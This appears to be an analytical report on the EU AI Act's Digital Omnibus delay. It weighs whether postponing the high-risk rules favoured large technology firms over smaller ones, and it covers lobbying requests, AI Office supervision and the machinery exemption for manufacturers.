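Companies that develop large language models have an indirect interest in the delay. Many recruitment tools run on another company's model, and Article 25(4) requires the toolmaker and the model developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the toolmaker needs to comply. This duty is among those postponed, so model developers can put off these agreements until December 2027. They must already give toolmakers some documentation under the rules for general-purpose models. When the European Parliament and Council postponed Article 25(4), they also added it to the list of duties whose breach can lead to a fine.

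### Compliance costs and firm size

Suppose that making one recruitment tool comply with the Act costs €300,000, which is within the range of the 2021 study for the Commission. A start-up with a turnover of €3 million would spend 10% of its annual turnover on that tool. A company with a turnover of €100 billion and twenty such tools would pay €6 million, or 0.006% of its turnover.

Postponing the cost saves much less than cancelling it. At 5% interest, a 16-month delay is worth about €20,000 to the start-up and €400,000 to the large company. Relative to turnover, the start-up saves over 1,600 times as much. This ratio stays the same if the exemption for systems already on the market cancels the cost entirely.

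The common argument that large firms cope better with regulation is a reason to doubt that the delay favoured them. If the high-risk rules are hardest on small companies, postponing them removes an advantage that large companies would have had from August 2026.

Research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives some support to this. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined which outside technology suppliers websites used before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Websites soon cut their use of suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that the law drove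 about a third of apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new apps fell by half.

The comparison with the AI Act is loose, because websites could drop a small advertising supplier in an afternoon, whereas a supermarket chain would need months to replace its recruitment software. But the chain would have a similar reason to prefer a large supplier, which is more likely to have complete documentation. The effect faded in 2018, which suggests that any advantage for large suppliers under the AI Act might not have lasted either.

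However, large firms may have been the only ones to gain much from the delay, if smaller firms didn't expect enforcement. Authorities would have looked first at famous companies, whose maximum fines are also far higher, while a careless start-up might have ignored the August deadline without anyone noticing. Nobody can test this yet, because no authority has enforced the high-risk rules.

Small companies' associations wanted relief. In March, the German AI Association (2026) welcomed the Omnibus as a correction to rules that had disproportionately burdened start-ups and smaller firms, and the European AI Forum (2025) complained of duplicate documentation and assessments. Lawmakers also gave smaller companies several concessions that large ones did not get. For example, any small or medium-sized company without partner or linked enterprises may now follow parts of the quality management rules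 in simplified form. The original Act allowed this only for the very smallest companies.

Campaigns that claim to speak for small firms deserve some caution, though. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes an open letter that Meta coordinated in September 2024 on behalf of European businesses. At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it.

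### What large firms asked for

Meta wanted a pause well before the Commission proposed one. In June 2025, Facebook Germany asked for a pause in implementing the Act and a better fit with copyright law and the rules for online platforms, in a German lobby register entry titled *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025). After the Commission had proposed its delay, Meta called for "a bolder pause and rethink" in a submission to the Irish government, reported by The Irish Times (2026).

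Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, compared such requests with the Commission's proposal. Many of their quotations come from replies to the Commission's consultation. The table compares the main requests with the final law.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until at least 12 months after standards or other support | CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE | Fixed dates instead |
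| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Refused |
| Stop registering systems that providers exempt themselves | DOT Europe, DIGITALEUROPE | Refused, but shorter entries |
| Allow sensitive data for correcting bias in all AI systems and models | Google | Granted under strict conditions |
| Twelve more months to mark AI-generated content | CCIA Europe | Four months, for existing systems only |
| Raise the computing threshold for models with systemic risk | CCIA Europe | No change |

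The delay was shorter than the associations wanted. If the Commission cites the standard on risk management in August 2027, as its progress so far suggests, a twelve-month wait from then would last until August 2028, but the law gives makers of stand-alone systems only until December 2027.

The closest match is on sensitive data. Google had asked to extend the permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the new Article 4a covers other AI systems and models.

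The fact that a law matches a request doesn't prove that the request caused it. Banks, start-ups and most governments also wanted the high-risk rules postponed, and the standards were late. The two campaign groups acknowledge in their section on data protection that insurers' lobbying was probably decisive for one change that technology firms also stood to gain from.

Large firms did have the money to lobby. LobbyControl puts the declared EU lobbying budgets of the biggest technology companies and associations at €73 million a year, with Meta at more than €10 million, Amazon at €9 million, Apple at €8 million and Microsoft at €7 million. The whole digital industry declares €151 million, up from €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The companies report these budgets themselves, and the totals cover every EU law they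 lobby on, so spending on the AI Act alone can't be determined from them.

Companies also had good access to the Commission. According to LobbyControl, they made up 114 of the 138 participants in its five workshops on the Digital Omnibus, while civil society organisations made up nine. The count doesn't show how many of the companies were large technology firms. In a letter summarised by the Future of Life Institute, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the Act's advisory forum, which is supposed to include civil society, still didn't exist in the spring of 2026, seven months after applications closed.

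Meta's meetings with members of Parliament are a rough test of its influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings with members of the three groups to the right of the EPP in the current term, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the previous term. In June, 33 members of those groups voted for the AI Omnibus and 135 abstained. If Meta wanted their votes for the delay, it got few. But one of the groups, the European Conservatives and Reformists, abstained because it thought the law simplified too little, which was also Meta's complaint.

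After the deal, CCIA Europe called the postponement "the bare minimum" and criticised a glaring gap between talk of simplification and the result. Trade associations have reason to sound disappointed with any deal, since they will soon ask for more. BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026) is more revealing. BSA, which represents makers of business software, was also disappointed, but it counted the high-risk delay as one of only two real simplifications in the deal. Its members include the kind of company that sells recruitment and personnel software. Newman's *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (2026) describes a victory for business in general, which seems closer to the evidence than a victory for Big Tech.

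### The rules that large firms still face

The dates did not change for the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to the largest AI developers, or for the Commission's power to fine companies that breach them. The new ban on nudifiers was partly a response to images made with Grok, a product of Elon Musk's xAI.

Companies with generative AI systems already on the market gained four more months to start marking those systems' output. This favoured established providers over newcomers, although a start-up with an existing image generator got the same extension as Google. CCIA Europe complained that developers and deployers would have almost no time before 2 August. That was true for new systems and for the duty to disclose deepfakes, but not for marking the output of existing systems.

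The lawmakers did not say whether a chatbot that receives a new model in September counts as the same system that was on the market in July. Large developers replace their models often, so the answer could have determined how much of the four months they could use.

#### One regulator for the largest firms

The AI Office's larger role mostly affects large technology firms. Under the original Act, the Office could already supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Office is now the only supervisor of such systems, and a corporate group can't avoid its supervision by putting the model in one subsidiary and the system in another.

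Once the high-risk rules apply, a large company that builds a recruitment tool on its own language model will answer to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar tool on another company's model will answer to a national authority. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the rule on AI Office supervision mainly concerns companies that develop both model and system, and that ordinary users of other companies' tools should stay outside it. The rule also excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, and the sectors that the negotiators reserved for national authorities in May.

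The AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can order a company to explain its system and keep documents, and it can make the company's promises legally binding. If it finds a breach, it can charge the company for the investigation. It must publish its decisions and name those involved. The maximum periodic penalty is 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about €41 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €300 billion.

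Large firms gain something from this arrangement because they deal with one regulator instead of 27. For AI inside the largest platforms, the AI Office also starts from the risk assessments and audits those platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act.

A single regulator can also choose not to act. A national authority that suspects one of these companies can only ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office belongs to the Commission, which is open to pressure from other governments. LobbyControl reports that in March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The new powers will therefore significantly burden large firms only if the Commission is willing to use them.

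#### The effect of the postponement

The postponement helped large technology firms that sell or use stand-alone systems, but it also helped their smaller competitors, probably more in relation to their size. The critics are right that large firms lobbied for it, but any claim that it strengthened those firms against smaller ones is probably wrong.

Large firms may still have gained time to lobby for further changes before the rules apply, an advantage that small firms can't easily use. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl expected this. Meta has already asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital laws, and BSA wants the Commission's coming review of them to go further. The value of that time depends on whether lawmakers reopen the Act again before December 2027.

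The EU database of high-risk systems should eventually name most providers of new stand-alone systems, so researchers could look up their size and nationality. It will miss older systems that stay exempt, and the public won't see the entries for policing and border control. A better test would compare suppliers' market shares in recruitment software in the EU and Britain before and after December 2027. If large suppliers gain share only in the EU once the rules start, the delay was protecting their smaller rivals.

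### Foreign and European manufacturers

The German Social Democrats' claim was about Parliament's plan to move products out of the AI Act, which lawmakers carried out only for machinery. Machinery law applies to imported machines as well as European ones, so the exemption as written doesn't favour foreign firms. The claim could be true only if foreign manufacturers saved more than European ones, or if European manufacturers lost an advantage that the AI Act gave them.

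Foreign manufacturers could save more per robot if they sell few in the EU. If complying with the AI Act costs €300,000 for each model of robot, a European maker that sells 1,000 robots in the EU would pay €300 per robot, and a foreign maker that sells 100 there would pay €3,000. Removing that cost might also bring in competitors that had stayed away. But a European maker with 100 sales would save just as much as the foreign one, and a foreign maker with large sales in the EU would save no more than its European rivals.

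European companies could also lose the advantage of knowing the rules first. The TÜV association, whose members earn money from testing, told heise online that abandoning common rules would endanger the chance to make European standards a global benchmark for trustworthy AI. Liberties warned that the Commission's original proposal would open the European market to less safe AI components. Neither group supported its argument with evidence that European manufacturers were ahead of foreign ones in meeting the Act's requirements.

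Many European manufacturers disagreed. Siemens and the Dutch company ASML called for the exclusion of machinery, according to Reuters. The German machine builders' association wanted lawmakers to prevent double regulation of AI in machines, according to plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. The heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens also signed an open letter before the May talks. heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that they demanded industrial AI without overlapping rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) presented lighter regulation as a way to strengthen Europe's "digital sovereignty", which opponents said it would weaken.

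These companies could be wrong about their own interests, or they could gain while foreign competitors gain more. They could also have exaggerated the benefit. On 7 May DIGITALEUROPE said that the machinery exemption would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. That is its highest estimate of the cost of complying with the whole AI Act, so DIGITALEUROPE is counting as duplicate even the work that machinery law will require once the Commission adds rules for AI.

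In a letter published by the Luxembourg broadcaster 100komma7.lu, the Greens argued more broadly that deregulation deepens Europe's dependence on American and Chinese platforms. That may be true of cloud services and data, but a robot maker's choice of cloud provider has little to do with whether its safety camera falls under the AI Act or machinery law.

The most visible corporate winner was Siemens, a large European technology firm. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that, weeks after the deal, the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, an unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the American company C3.ai while he is envoy. Van Sparrentak objected that companies that had fought AI rules for themselves would now decide how Europe adopts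 AI.

The Social Democrats' claim is unproven. It is probably wrong about established machine makers but could be right about foreign companies with small sales in the EU. Testing it would require data on each manufacturer's EU sales and certification costs, by country of origin, before and after the new machinery requirements apply in August 2028. Trade statistics would not be enough, because they don't separate machines with high-risk AI from other machines.
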